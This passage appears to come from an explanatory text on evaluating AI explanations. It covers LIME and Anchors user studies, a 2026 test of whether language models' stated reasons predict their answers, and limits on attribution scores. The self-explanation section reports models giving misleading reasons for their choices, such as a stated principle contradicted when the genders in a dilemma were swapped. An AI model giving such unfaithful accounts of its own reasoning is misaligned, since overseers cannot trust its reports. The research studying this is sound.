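| First picture | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Second picture | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

Students with anchors answered less often but were almost always right, and they took about half as long per prediction. Students with LIME's scores were often confident but wrong. On the first picture, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 62% with no explanation. A second explanation did not always help, and on rearrests it lowered the accuracy of students using LIME from 98% to 73%.

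Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, required participants to answer every question. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 undergraduates, who predicted the same model outputs first without explanations and then with them. Some questions used new inputs, and others used altered versions of inputs that had been explained. They chose cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, because otherwise students could have done well just by giving the correct label.

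Besides LIME and Anchors, they tested explanations showing a similar training example, explanations showing step-by-step edits that led to the opposite prediction, and all four combined. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% margins of error. Without explanations, students were right 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% on census records.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
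|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Similar example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Edits to the opposite prediction | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped with film reviews. The margins of error are wide enough that LIME could have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by eight, so the study doesn't prove that explanations of text are useless. LIME's gain on census records is the only clear one in the table. Even that gain could be partly due to people seeing the same questions twice, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

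One film-review example shows why anchors may not have helped. The model labelled a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was "bittersweet". The altered sentence had "teary" in place of that word and two other changes, and the model labelled it negative. The anchor no longer applied, so it didn't help the students predict the new label. LIME did no better, because it gave the changed words tiny scores. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were right.

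Both studies used the same census data to predict income, but Anchors did better in one and LIME in the other. The "I don't know" option probably explains much of this difference. If the students in the 2018 study had guessed at random whenever they skipped an income question, those with anchors would have been right about 72% of the time and those with LIME about 66%. This would shrink the gap from 32 points to about 5, which is within the later study's margins of error. The 2018 study also didn't balance the cases by whether the model was right.

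The tasks also differed. An anchor such as "What" covers many questions about a picture, whereas "bittersweet" will rarely appear in another film review. The two ways of scoring suit different users. People who can refer doubtful cases to someone else benefit from knowing when a rule doesn't apply, while people who have to decide every case need an explanation that covers them all.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Across all methods, they found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8, but raised students' accuracy by only one percentage point.

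### A language model's own reasons as predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the prediction test to the reasons language models give for their own answers. It tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions were table records rewritten as text, such as a description of a patient followed by a question about heart disease. The second question in each pair came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two details.

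Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question, and predicted the second answer with and without the tested model's explanation. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

The gain is the share of errors that an explanation removes, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a gain of 25%. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Gains averaged 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas about car accidents.

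Some explanations were badly misleading. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. For the ten models with published figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

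Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations produced a larger gain, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. The researchers take this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, which may be true. But explanations from a model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining still provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the gain is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since a reasonable guess at why anyone would give that answer works nearly as well.

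The study did not test LIME or Anchors on the same questions, but applying the formula for normalised gain to Hase and Bansal's results allows a rough comparison. LIME's gain is about 38% on census records and 3% on film reviews, while Anchors' is 17% and 5%. LIME's gain on census records matches that of the best self-explanations, but the margin of error runs from 8% to 69%, and Hase and Bansal's predictors were students, not language models. The comparison provides no evidence that written reasons help predictors more than word scores do.

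Written reasons have an advantage when a detail changes to something new. If a patient's age changes from 45 to 70, a score for "45" is little help in predicting the effect of "70", and an anchor containing "45" no longer applies. If the model wrote "the patient is fairly young", a reader can apply that criterion to both ages. Word scores and anchors have the advantage of being derived from the model's outputs on altered texts. Written reasons are not, so someone has to test whether the model follows them.

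### What word scores cannot guarantee

Prediction tests measure whether an explanation helped in the cases tested. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns what a user can safely conclude from scores in general. It covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

Suppose a model has a single numerical input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 10. The scores of a complete method add up to the difference between these outputs, so the input has to get a score of 1. But the output might still be rising at 10, or it might have peaked at 8 and be falling. The score is the same in both cases, so the user can't tell from the score whether increasing the input would raise the output.

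The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, because the model's function can bend somewhere between the input and the baseline to produce that score. This requires a baseline at least partly outside the region the user is asking about, and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are.

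Suppose a user applies some procedure to the scores to decide whether small changes to a feature affect the output. If the procedure is guaranteed to detect any sensitive model at least 90% of the time, it can't also be guaranteed to correctly identify an insensitive one more than 10% of the time. Ignoring the scores and answering "sensitive" at random 90% of the time would give equally good guarantees. The same limit applies to deciding whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.

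This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but ran no experiments on text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to chance.

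The theorem also requires features that can take more than a few values, so it applies to the numbers in a word vector but not directly to whether a word is present or absent. Shapley values for whole words can still fail in a similar way, since they could not distinguish the review classifier from a plain weighted sum.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. Group scores would also solve the problem for the review classifier, whose formula is already a sum of terms for groups of words.

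### Asking the model directly

A user with a precise question can often skip the scores and run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for detecting sensitivity to a feature, provided that there is a known limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Suppose the user tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ of the original and looks for a change in output of more than $\varepsilon$. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability

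$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries detect a sensitive model 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries.

Deleting words is simpler to test, because each word is either there or not. Checking whether deleting any combination of ten chosen words would change the output takes at most 1,023 queries, one for each combination, and doesn't require a limit on how fast the output changes. The answer is exact if the model always gives the same output for the same text, but it covers only those deletions from that one review. A user would have to run the model again to see the effect of replacing "good" with "great".
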